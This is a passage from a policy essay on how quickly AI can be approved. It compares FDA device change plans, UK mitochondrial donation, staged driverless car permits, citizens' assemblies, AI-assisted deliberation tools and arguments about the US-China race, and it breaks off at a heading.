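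Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that Dabek and colleagues examined had a change plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a missed opportunity but could not identify why so few makers used the plans. Use is growing in radiology, where *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Across all fields, 170 devices had a plan, including some without AI.

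One likely reason for the low uptake is that a maker must know its next improvements in advance. It also gains nothing from a plan if its best idea turns out to be one the plan doesn't cover. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. For example, Imvaria could not use its plan to turn Fibresolve into a program that recommends treatment.

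### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

The FDA's reviewers take for granted that diagnosing lung disease is good. When scientists learned to create embryos with DNA from three people, British regulators had no such agreement that it should be done.

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe, incurable disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main DNA from their fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The technique was controversial because a daughter born this way could pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her own children. British law banned clinics from using such embryos, but in 2008 Parliament let ministers propose an exception, which both houses would have to approve.

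| Stage | When | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Three scientific reviews | 2011 to 2014 | Found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but asked for more experiments |
| Ethical review and public consultation | 2012 to early 2013 | Found general support, provided that regulation was strict |
| Draft rules and votes in Parliament | February 2014 to February 2015 | Made the exception lawful, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords |
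| Rules take effect | October 2015 | Let clinics apply for a licence |
| Fourth scientific review and the regulator's decision | 2016 | Allowed "cautious clinical use" |
| First licence | March 2017 | Authorised one clinic, in Newcastle |
| First patients approved | 2018 | Let treatment begin, case by case |
| Births | Fewer than five by April 2023, eight by July 2025 | Gave the first British evidence of results |

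The UK Parliament voted on rules for mitochondrial replacement therapy about four years after the first scientific review, and the regulator approved the first patients about three years after the vote. RTÉ and BioNews give the later dates, and Science Chronicle's *U.K. sees success in mitochondrial replacement therapy* (2025) reports the early births. The Commons debated the rules for only 90 minutes, but officials, churches, patients and scientists had spent the years before that arguing over whether it was right to alter an embryo in this way.

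A shorter public debate might not have brought the treatment much sooner, because laboratory work was going on at the same time. The scientific panel asked for further safety experiments throughout, and the regulator still wanted another scientific review after Parliament had voted. AI agencies could likewise consult the public while testers are still examining an early version of a capability.

People disagree about whether the result justified the effort. The regulator had approved 32 applications, but the clinic had used the technique with only 22 patients. A critic in Healthed's *Babies born with DNA from three people hailed as breakthrough* asks whether eight babies were worth almost two decades of campaigning, debate and research. Thompson, in *Mitochondrial donation*, a commentary for the medical charity Wellcome, presents the births as proof that breakthroughs are possible when policy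 keeps pace with science.

The number of babies born is a poor measure of the approval process because it depends heavily on how many women are eligible and how often the treatment works. Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born* reports that eight of the 22 patients became pregnant, and that the children's levels of faulty DNA were undetectable or well below those that cause symptoms. The process gave a contested technique clear legal authority, and the fertility regulator, HFEA, still assesses each application under the limits Parliament set in 2015.

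But the technique was essentially the same in 2018 as in 2015, so the approval was still relevant when treatment began. British caution also did not stop the technique from being used elsewhere. According to BioNews, children had already been born through it in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece by the time the regulator confirmed the first British births.

### Driverless cars, one stage at a time

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its motor vehicle department began issuing permits for tests with a safety driver in 2014 and for tests without one in 2018. It requires a further permit for general use, and a separate state commission decides who may carry paying passengers. Google's driverless-car project, now the company Waymo, received its first test permit in 2014. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any time of day. For much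 of those nine years the cars could not safely drive themselves around a city, so regulation was not the main cause of the delay.

Staged permits produce evidence during the rollout, because companies have to report collisions before the state gives them more freedom. They also make it easier to reverse a decision, and let the regulator act against one company without banning the technology. In October 2023 a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, while Waymo kept operating.

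Britain passed a general law first and left the detailed rules for later. Its legal reform bodies studied driverless cars from 2018 to January 2022, and Parliament took about six months to pass the Automated Vehicles Act, in May 2024. Ministers had hoped for cars without safety drivers by 2026, but within a year of the Act the government was aiming for the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*. On that timetable, writing the detailed rules would take about six times as long as passing the law.

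To shorten the wait, the government brought the section of the Act on permits for driverless taxis and buses into force early, on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*). In *Automated vehicles*, Gardner (2026) describes the resulting pilot scheme as a bridge between trials with a safety driver and a full commercial launch, with regulators using the pilot to gather evidence for the permanent rules. This method is promising for AI laws too, since officials can correct a rule more easily before it becomes permanent.

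Some decisions remain slow or disputed because they concern who controls the streets and how much inconvenience a city should accept for cheaper taxis. Better testing would not settle these questions. San Francisco officials complained that driverless cars were blocking fire engines, but the state had the final say. In London, a company needs the consent of the city's transport authority as well as a national permit. Mondaq's *Self-Driving Vehicles Take to the Road* reports that the authority's commissioner has indicated that no autonomous vehicle now operating in Britain meets London's requirements. London's system gives local representatives more power, but a company that wants to operate nationwide may have to negotiate with many such bodies.

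### Models whose uses nobody can list

A regulator of general-purpose AI could try all of these methods, but each depends on something that such a model may lack.

| Method | What it depends on | Problem with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a product already on sale | The new product has the same purpose | A new model may do things that the old one could not |
| Advance approval of changes | The maker can list and test them | Developers discover some capabilities only after training |
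| Permits in stages | The regulator can limit where and how people use the product | One release can reach millions of users with different purposes |
| Fees that pay for reviewers | The agency can hire enough experts | Most of the experts work for the companies |

Staged permits transfer best to AI. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it to a few customers, much as California restricted driverless cars to certain streets. This restriction is looser than California's, though, because a customer can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. The method also fails once a developer publishes the model's weights.

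The FDA has faced these problems in medicine. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it acknowledges that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A medical chatbot, for example, may receive any sentence a patient can type, whereas Fibresolve receives a scan and gives one of two answers.

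The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a possible exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product uses a language model for conversation, but a fixed protocol governs what the model does and a clinician supervises. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative AI device. Either way, UpDoc obtained clearance by limiting what a general-purpose model could do.

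For broader products, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test medical students' knowledge and judgment on a sample of the cases they might meet, and new doctors then work under supervision. A chatbot would similarly take standard tests, followed by trials in realistic conditions. The required evidence would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a mistake could do. By that measure, the contract assistant would have needed much closer scrutiny when it moved from explaining leases to signing them.

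The comparison with doctors is weak because a person who passes an examination in June is much the same doctor in September, while a chatbot may be running on a different model by then. Many medical products use a general-purpose model from another company, and their makers may not be able to see how that company trained or updated it, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently released major models about every two months, so two new ones could arrive during a review as long as the 130 days the FDA spent on Fibresolve's change plan.

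The FDA suggests that model developers could confidentially file technical details and promise to announce updates, so that device makers could refer to the file in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose the details. The FDA would also evaluate only the finished medical product, not the underlying model. That is sensible for a medical regulator, but the same model may also write software, give legal advice and search for security flaws. Other regulators would have to examine those uses, or somebody would have to test the model itself before release, as the proposals for frontier models would require.

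The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release measures one frozen version while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good for products that change often, as long as someone notices the harm in time and can withdraw the product. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) observes that the FDA has endorsed such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The change plans that the FDA has approved for radiology software are not encouraging, because their public summaries do not specify what drop in performance would require a maker to retrain its program.

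## Whether public deliberation can be shortened

An agency can review products faster by hiring staff or approving updates in advance, but that does not settle whether something should be done at all, as Britain had to decide with mitochondrial donation. AI raises similar questions, such as whether machines should be allowed to sign leases, and people may need time to work out what they think before a legislature allows it. Some governments and AI companies have tried to shorten that time, and some researchers want AI systems to do part of the deliberating.

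The stages are easiest to see in a citizens' assembly, where people chosen by lot to resemble the population study a question, discuss it and make recommendations.

### Four days in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers' report, describes how it worked:

- **Recruiting.** The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Over several weeks 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend for four days. A weighted lottery picked 40.
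- **Learning.** On the first day and the second morning, members heard from researchers and two members of parliament, and questioned them.
- **Discussion.** From the second afternoon to the end of the third day, they sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues, reduced these to five and set objectives for each.
- **Recommendations.** On the last day they drafted 20 proposals, debated them and voted, while an editor changed the wording on a large screen in front of them.
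- **Official response.** The organisers published the report in February 2026 as a basis for political debate. They had no commitment from the government to act on it.

The meetings fitted into 16 days, but recruiting and publishing took longer. The organisers think short deadlines partly explain why only about one person in ten replied. Rushed recruitment can distort the result. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered the questionnaire but only 7% of those who volunteered for the assembly, and the lottery could only partly correct this.

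The proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on companies whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They are priorities more than rules, and an official could not use any of them to decide whether to license the contract assistant. The members wrote that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

Assemblies that produce detailed policy take longer. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate brought 150 people together for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and cost about €5.4 million. Climate Assembly UK brought 108 people together between January and May 2020 and cost about £520,000. Both sums are very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is not a serious obstacle to holding a few assemblies a year.

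Governments often take longer to respond than citizens take to deliberate. Ireland's assembly spent five months on abortion and made its recommendations in April 2017, but the referendum came 13 months later. Halving the assembly's time would have shortened the whole process by only about a seventh. France passed its climate law 14 months after the convention finished its proposals.

### Taiwan's afternoon of deliberation and its fraud law

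A deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is faster because participants don't have to draft anything. Researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss a set of policy options in small groups and question experts, and the researchers then survey them again to measure what they think after some reflection.

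Taiwan held a deliberation of this kind on 23 March 2024, when fraudsters were flooding social media with deepfake advertisements. Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects, reports that the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. That afternoon 447 people met online in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people working in digital fields. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* explains that participants discussed policy options under four topics, including whether large platforms should regulate themselves. Software ran the meetings, but Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later described the one simple rule as "AI only facilitates", so people with an idea had to persuade the nine others at their table before it went further.

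The ministry then presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the transcript of its *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. In July, less than four months after the deliberation, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud act that requires large advertising platforms to verify their advertisers' identities.

This is the best example of fast deliberation leading to a law, but the public support existed before the afternoon's discussion. Afterward, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, and 85.5% wanted heavy fines for platforms that misused AI. According to ministry figures quoted in a Japanese note on Scrapbox, both majorities had been slightly larger beforehand, at 88.5% and 89.9%. Hearing the arguments made a few people more cautious.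 The government usefully learned that support for the law would survive a debate, but an afternoon of discussion may achieve much less on a question that divides people.

Fewer than 1% of the people who received the text message replied. Organisers can match such a sample to the population by age or region, but not by how much people care about online fraud.

AI did not speed up the drafting either. The ministry had a tool for summarising the discussions, but Tang says officials wrote the act after "old-fashioned reading" of the record. They could move quickly because the ministry that commissioned the deliberation was already preparing a law.

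The law took time to work. In August 2024 an opinion piece in the Taipei Times complained that fake advertising had "spun completely out of control". Losses from online scams fell by half in the first 12 months of the government's wider anti-fraud campaign, according to DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*. The campaign also included new detection tools and a public reporting system, so it is hard to tell how much the deliberation contributed to the fall.

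### Forums that companies run

AI companies can reach far more people than any assembly. The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives examples in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2022 Meta, working with Stanford, held small online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude in one week, in 70 languages.

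Anthropic's interviews were quick because the participants never met. Each talked to an AI, and all were already customers, so the exercise was a very large survey with open questions. Landemore also doubts that the companies will use what they learn. She advised a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways of gathering public input, and she says it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow.

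California's government also opened an online consultation on AI to every resident in May 2026. It reported in October that the self-selected participants most wanted corporate accountability for harm, protection from AI's demands on resources, and rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026).

Landemore suggests using fast methods first and slower ones later. AI companies would ask their users worldwide what AI should and should never do, and publish a draft within months. People would then debate and revise it online. Finally, national assemblies and a global one could confirm, amend or replace it. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But those corrections took a century or more. If developers trained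 several generations of models on the interim draft, the assemblies might find the draft as hard to change as any other entrenched technology.

### The Habermas Machine

McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* lists 11 ways to use AI in assemblies alone. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) concentrates on three uses of AI in deliberation: prompting people to reflect before they speak, grouping and summarising thousands of comments, and moderating many discussions at once. Each extra participant then requires computing power but very little staff time.

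The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and published in 2024. Its makers describe it again in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*:

1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of statements, perhaps 32, that try to express common ground.
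3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners.
4. Members criticise the statement they like best. The system writes new versions that take the criticism into account and holds another simulated election.
5. Members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

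Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than human mediators' statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes.

The time saved is small, because a whole round on one question lasted about 15 minutes and people spent most of it writing, reading and ranking. Using AI to mediate would matter more in a group of 10,000, whose opinions no human mediator could read. Tessler and colleagues think the design could in principle work at that scale, but they tested it on small groups. Participants in the experiment also arrived with their opinions. The organizers of a real assembly would still have to recruit people and give them time to learn about the subject.

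Later work has mostly raised questions about fairness. The machine gave minority views proportional weight in its first statements but too much weight after the round of criticism. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that summaries by language models, by contrast, systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) adds that few public bodies have staff who could detect such errors. A government could process 50,000 responses in 48 hours and publish a report without anyone noticing that it presented a disagreement as a consensus.

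### Generative social choice

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. On abortion or the pace of AI there may be no such statement. Generative social choice, a method that computer scientists led by Sara Fish developed, instead produces a short list of statements that together represent everyone. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, explain and criticise it. With 100 people and a list of five statements, it works roughly like this:

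1. Participants write down their views, rate statements by other people and answer questions about their values.
2. A language model uses each person's answers to predict how strongly that person would support any other statement, including one that nobody has written yet.
3. The model writes new statements. An algorithm looks for the one that some group of 20 people, a fifth of the total, would support most strongly. It adds the statement to the list and assigns it to those 20.
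4. The algorithm repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, until five statements cover everyone.
5. Participants read the statement that the algorithm assigned to them and judge how well it fits.

The method mathematically guarantees that if at least 20 people would all support some statement at a certain strength, at least one of them will receive a statement that he or she supports that strongly. The list therefore cannot leave the whole group unrepresented. But the guarantee assumes that the model's predictions are correct.

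A large consultation requires some kind of prediction. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) describes the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each idea. If 10,000 people each propose one idea, the table has 100 million cells. If each person rates 50 ideas, 99.5% of the cells stay empty, and software has to estimate the missing ratings before it can identify which ideas represent the group.

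In a trial on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive for people who never met, but Lazar and Manuali point out that 16% were less satisfied, and they expect people to be more critical when the stakes are real. The method also leaves out the hardest step, since a parliament that received five incompatible statements on abortion would know more about the public's views but would still have to choose a policy.

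### Agents that stand in for people

A more radical way to save time is to have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published a test of "pluralistic agents", each of which interviews one person and then argues for that person's views (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*).

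The researchers recruited Americans to match the population by age, gender, race and politics, and analysed the answers of 746 of them. Each person had to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI topic. On privacy, for instance, the money could go towards limits on government surveillance or towards people's ownership of their data. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one they spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents, in another they sent an agent to speak for them, and in another they gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

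| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 | Average change in the person's own budget |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking for oneself | 7.6 | 15.4 percentage points |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 | 13.9 percentage points |
| Telling a single AI system | 6.1 | Not given |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking for oneself, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire given after each process. It was 58% when people compared the processes directly at the end, and only 40% in ratings made during the discussions. People clearly preferred an agent to a single system, but how close having an agent came to speaking for themselves depends on the measure.

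The study also did not compare agents with human deliberation, since even those who spoke for themselves talked only to machines. When participants were asked to imagine a discussion with other people, they split evenly on whether they would prefer it to sending an agent.

Before involving real people, the team tested the agents on simulated ones. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, the simulated people accepted the policy so readily that every discussion ended as early as it could. A public that agreed this easily would be a poor check on anyone. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to disagree.

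They then ran 5,947 simulated budget discussions to see what gave an agent influence. Agents got more of what they wanted if their owners told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. Speaking later and running on Claude Opus 5 also helped, while agents running on Mistral Large did worst. A fair system could make all messages the same length and rotate the speaking order. It would be harder to stop richer participants from buying a more persuasive model. Requiring everybody to use the same model would prevent this, but it would give that model's developer influence over the whole debate.

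### Representatives that act at AI speed

These agents still need somebody to organise the discussion. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose standing AI representatives that could respond for the public at any time. In their example, a powerful company plans a construction project that would displace many people, and its AI system obtains the permits before anyone can object. AI representatives for the public could negotiate limits on the project while the company's system was still applying.

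Edelman and colleagues think that predicting what people would prefer is too weak a basis for shortening deliberation. A preference may reflect a passing mood or an advertisement, and we can know what someone prefers without knowing why. They would record people's values instead. In one experiment, a chatbot asked Americans how ChatGPT should advise a girl considering an abortion, and kept asking until it reached the concern behind the first answer. Someone who began by citing the Bible might turn out to care that the girl could talk to people with more experience of life. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in that situation. Many such judgments form a "moral graph", which shows which values people consider wiser in which situations. In a representative sample, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

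An AI representative would apply this map to new cases and give reasons that people could check. If an update let the contract assistant sign leases, the representative might object within minutes, citing the value that tenants should be able to refuse terms they do not understand.

Nobody has given such a representative real authority. The proposal's hardest problem, which Edelman and colleagues raise but leave open, is how AI representatives can keep their democratic legitimacy while "operating at speeds that preclude real-time human oversight". If people can check a representative's reasons only after it has acted, they can hold it accountable but may be unable to undo the harm.

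### The argument that deliberation needs time

Many democratic theorists think the time people spend deliberating is the part that matters, while all these methods treat it as something to minimize. A tenant may come to an assembly wanting to ban machine-signed leases, then hear a landlord with one flat explain what a lawyer charges. The landlord may hear from someone who signed a lease she could not read. If both leave with different views, an AI system that perfectly predicted their original opinions would have missed what the assembly produced.

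Enríquez and colleagues want more AI in deliberation, but they write that "deliberation is inherently slow" and that people cannot understand others' views and revise their own any faster without losing what makes the process democratic. They would use AI to make information easier to obtain and leave the thinking to people.

Lazar and Manuali apply the point to AI proxies. A proxy that works from an initial survey treats its owner's opinions as fixed. Designers could partly solve this by surveying the owner again, but the owner would still never meet anyone who disagrees. Political conflict also brings out facts and ideas that nobody mentioned in a survey, while a simulated debate can only draw on what people already told the model. Above all, people who lose need a reason to accept the result. After a vote they can check the count, but they cannot inspect how a language model turned 10,000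 opinions into one statement, and another run might have produced a different statement.

A simulated public is not accountable to anyone. Voters can demand an explanation from an official and remove a representative who misjudges them, but they cannot vote an AI proxy out of office. Its developer is also unelected and may never learn of the proxy's mistakes. This objection would remain even if the predictions were flawless, because a decision's authority depends on who authorised it as well as on whether people like it.

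Two theorists of social acceleration explain why the pressure to hurry is itself dangerous. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that technology and markets speed up but democracies cannot form a collective will any faster, because a more diverse society needs longer to agree. The political scientist William Scheuerman argues that this pressure shifts power to the executive. Liberal constitutions gave legislatures the slow work of making general rules for the future and left urgent action to presidents and ministers, who therefore make more of the decisions when everything seems urgent. The order that took Fable 5 offline within days fits his account fairly well.

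The argument against replacing people with proxies is very strong, but it also exposes a weakness in assemblies. The 40 members in Lausanne had four days to reflect and ended with a more favourable view of AI than they started with. The roughly two million other French-speaking Swiss are asked to trust that change of mind without having gone through the same deliberation. Tang says the hardest part of such exercises is carrying the consensus back to people's communities. An assembly's members can at least explain their reasons to a neighbour or a journalist.

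The evidence on changing minds is also less clear than the theory. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who sent an agent revised their own budgets nearly as much as people who spoke for themselves. Being interviewed may have been enough to make them think. But some people would change their answers just because they were asked twice, and the study had no comparison group that was only asked twice.

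### How much each stage can be shortened

| Stage | A fast real example | What could make it faster | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Several weeks in Switzerland | A standing pool of people who have agreed to serve | Hurried invitations attract an unusual group |
| Learning | A day and a half in Lausanne | Briefings prepared early, with AI to translate and explain | People still have to understand the material |
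| Discussion | One afternoon in Taiwan | Very little, though many groups can meet at once | People need time to change their minds |
| Recommendations | One day in Lausanne | AI drafts and summaries | Members have to check that the text says what they meant |
| Official response | Under four months in Taiwan, from deliberation to law | A deadline for the legislature to accept or reject the proposals | Politicians have to want to act |

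The most time can be saved before and after deliberation, and this does not require AI. A country that kept a pool of willing citizens could fill an assembly in days. A legislature that promised a vote within three months of receiving the recommendations would save far more time than the Habermas Machine could. Adding groups, as Taiwan did, lets more people deliberate but does not reduce the time each person needs.

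With such preparation, an assembly could study a question, meet over two weekends and report within about two months. The length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months. If a vote followed three months after the report, the whole process would take about five months, which is slow for approving a single model but quick for making a rule that covers many models.

Deliberating before a capability arrives would remove most of this time from the approval cycle. A forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, recommends that assemblies settle in advance what society values, how much risk it will accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would diagnose and respond to incidents, and an assembly would later review whether the experts had stayed within those limits. Citizens could have decided years ago that no machine may bind a tenant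 to a contract without a person's confirmation, and an agency could then have applied that rule on the day the contract assistant became able to sign. The method fails for capabilities that nobody foresaw, so an agency would need the power to put those on hold while an assembly met.

No one has tested whether AI can safely shorten the discussion itself. Researchers could put the same disputed question to a human assembly and to AI agents representing the same people, then compare the recommendations. They would also have to ask the losing side in each case whether they accepted the result.

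## Whether competition with other countries rules out waiting

A waiting period binds only the country that adopts it. If the United States held back a new model until an agency or an assembly had considered it, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Many American officials conclude that a democracy in such a race cannot afford approval in advance. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rivals will not wait.
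2. A country that loses its lead cannot regain it.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than going without whatever public approval secures.

The conclusion needs all three.

### Trump's race and the Pentagon's 30 days

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. The next day Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only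 "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

Trump had already acted on this view. In May he called off signing an order on AI oversight, and The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026) reports that he did so to keep the lead over China. In June he signed an order that made the review of new models voluntary.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, went further. In a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered the department's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This is slightly looser than the requirement Enow described, because Hegseth made the ability to deploy within 30 days a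 main criterion for choosing suppliers but did not order every new model into service.

He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, so Congress could still impose a wait. On the third premise, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By that reasoning, a model that does not reliably do what its users intend may still be worth deploying. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

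The 30 days begin when a company releases a model. If a law delayed the release by three months to get public approval, the military would also get the model three months later, unless Congress exempted it. An exemption would address much of the Pentagon's concern and keep the approval requirement for everyone else, but it would also let some of the most dangerous uses go ahead without public approval.

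### China's own approval in advance

Enow describes the fear behind the first premise, which is that China's government could decide on a Monday to put a new model into its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. She gives no source for this, and it is wrong for products offered to the public, because Chinese companies need permission before they launch a chatbot.

The Chinese government began with rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other machine-made text, sound and images. It issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. Providers have to verify their users' identities and label content that might mislead people. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration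 of China, the internet regulator.

Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, four months after the regulator published a draft. California's SB 53 took effect a year after it was introduced. In practice a company must now register a public chatbot before launch. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the company must test the model on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, a limit meant to discourage developers from blocking everything sensitive.

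The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and the total passed 600 by November 2025. An office that can handle hundreds of services a year could handle the two dozen or so major models that five leading developers might release without a backlog. But the regulator mostly checks what a chatbot may talk about, which takes much less expertise than finding out whether a model can break into a hardened network.

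China's generative AI rules set no deadline for a decision. Regulators have 30 working days to process a complete algorithm filing, but the whole wait can be much longer. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, more than five months later, partly because officials were still writing the rules. China has accepted waits at least as long as the three months that American officials fear, and its companies have remained competitive.

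This refutes the first premise only for public launches. The generative AI rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model, use it for research and supply it to customers abroad without registering. The state can also exempt itself. The registration system is therefore no evidence that China would slow the research that worries Amodei or keep its army from using a new model.

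China's registration system requires approval in advance but not democratic consent. The regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, and the first category of risk in its testing standard is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overturn the political system. Officials invited comments on the draft rules and softened several of them. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out the people who wrote the rules or campaign freely against them, and no independent court can strike the rules down. A tenant in Shanghai may get a carefully tested contract assistant without having had a say in whether such assistants should exist. China has shown that a large country can make AI companies wait, but its regulator skips the slow work of getting the public's consent, which democracies are trying to preserve.

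The Chinese government has given little encouragement to slowing development itself. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, Scribner reports, a Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation, competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, nevertheless calls the belief that China will keep racing if America slows "complete BS". That belief remains untested because the United States has not slowed down.

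### What a three-month wait would cost

The effect of waiting depends on how far ahead the United States is. The estimates in the first three rows below come from PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*. Suppose a law delays one major release a year by three months, and the delay shortens the US lead by the full three months.

| Estimate | Date | American lead | Lead after a three-month loss |
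|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia | September 2025 | "Nanoseconds" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | 6 to 18 months | 3 to 15 months |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 4 to 8 months | 1 to 5 months |

Huang's remark was not a measurement, and his company wanted to sell more chips to China. By all the other estimates, the United States would still be ahead after one wait. AISI found that downloadable models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

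If the three-month loss recurred every year, a four-month lead would last 16 months and an eight-month lead 32 months. But such a rule would shorten the lead by at most three months a year. A company waiting for permission to release one model can keep working on the next, so the review might delay the model's release without delaying the company's research. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point about the order Trump called off in May. The Star quotes her as expecting that a light review focused on national security "probably won't slow leading US labs much".

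The calculation fails if the rule covers every major model and stops all other work during each halt. Anthropic's major models came about two and a half months apart in 2026. If a three-month halt had followed each one, the cycle would have lasted five and a half months, and the company would have lost about six and a half months of progress a year. At that rate, it would have used up a four-month lead in a little over seven months.

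The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead represents. At the current doubling time, a rival three months ahead has models that handle tasks 1.7 times as long. If AI research became so automated that task length doubled every month, the rival's models would handle tasks eight times as long. A wait that would do little damage to a country's competitive position today could then be very damaging, although that is also when the public would most need time to decide.

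### Whether slowing American companies slows Chinese ones

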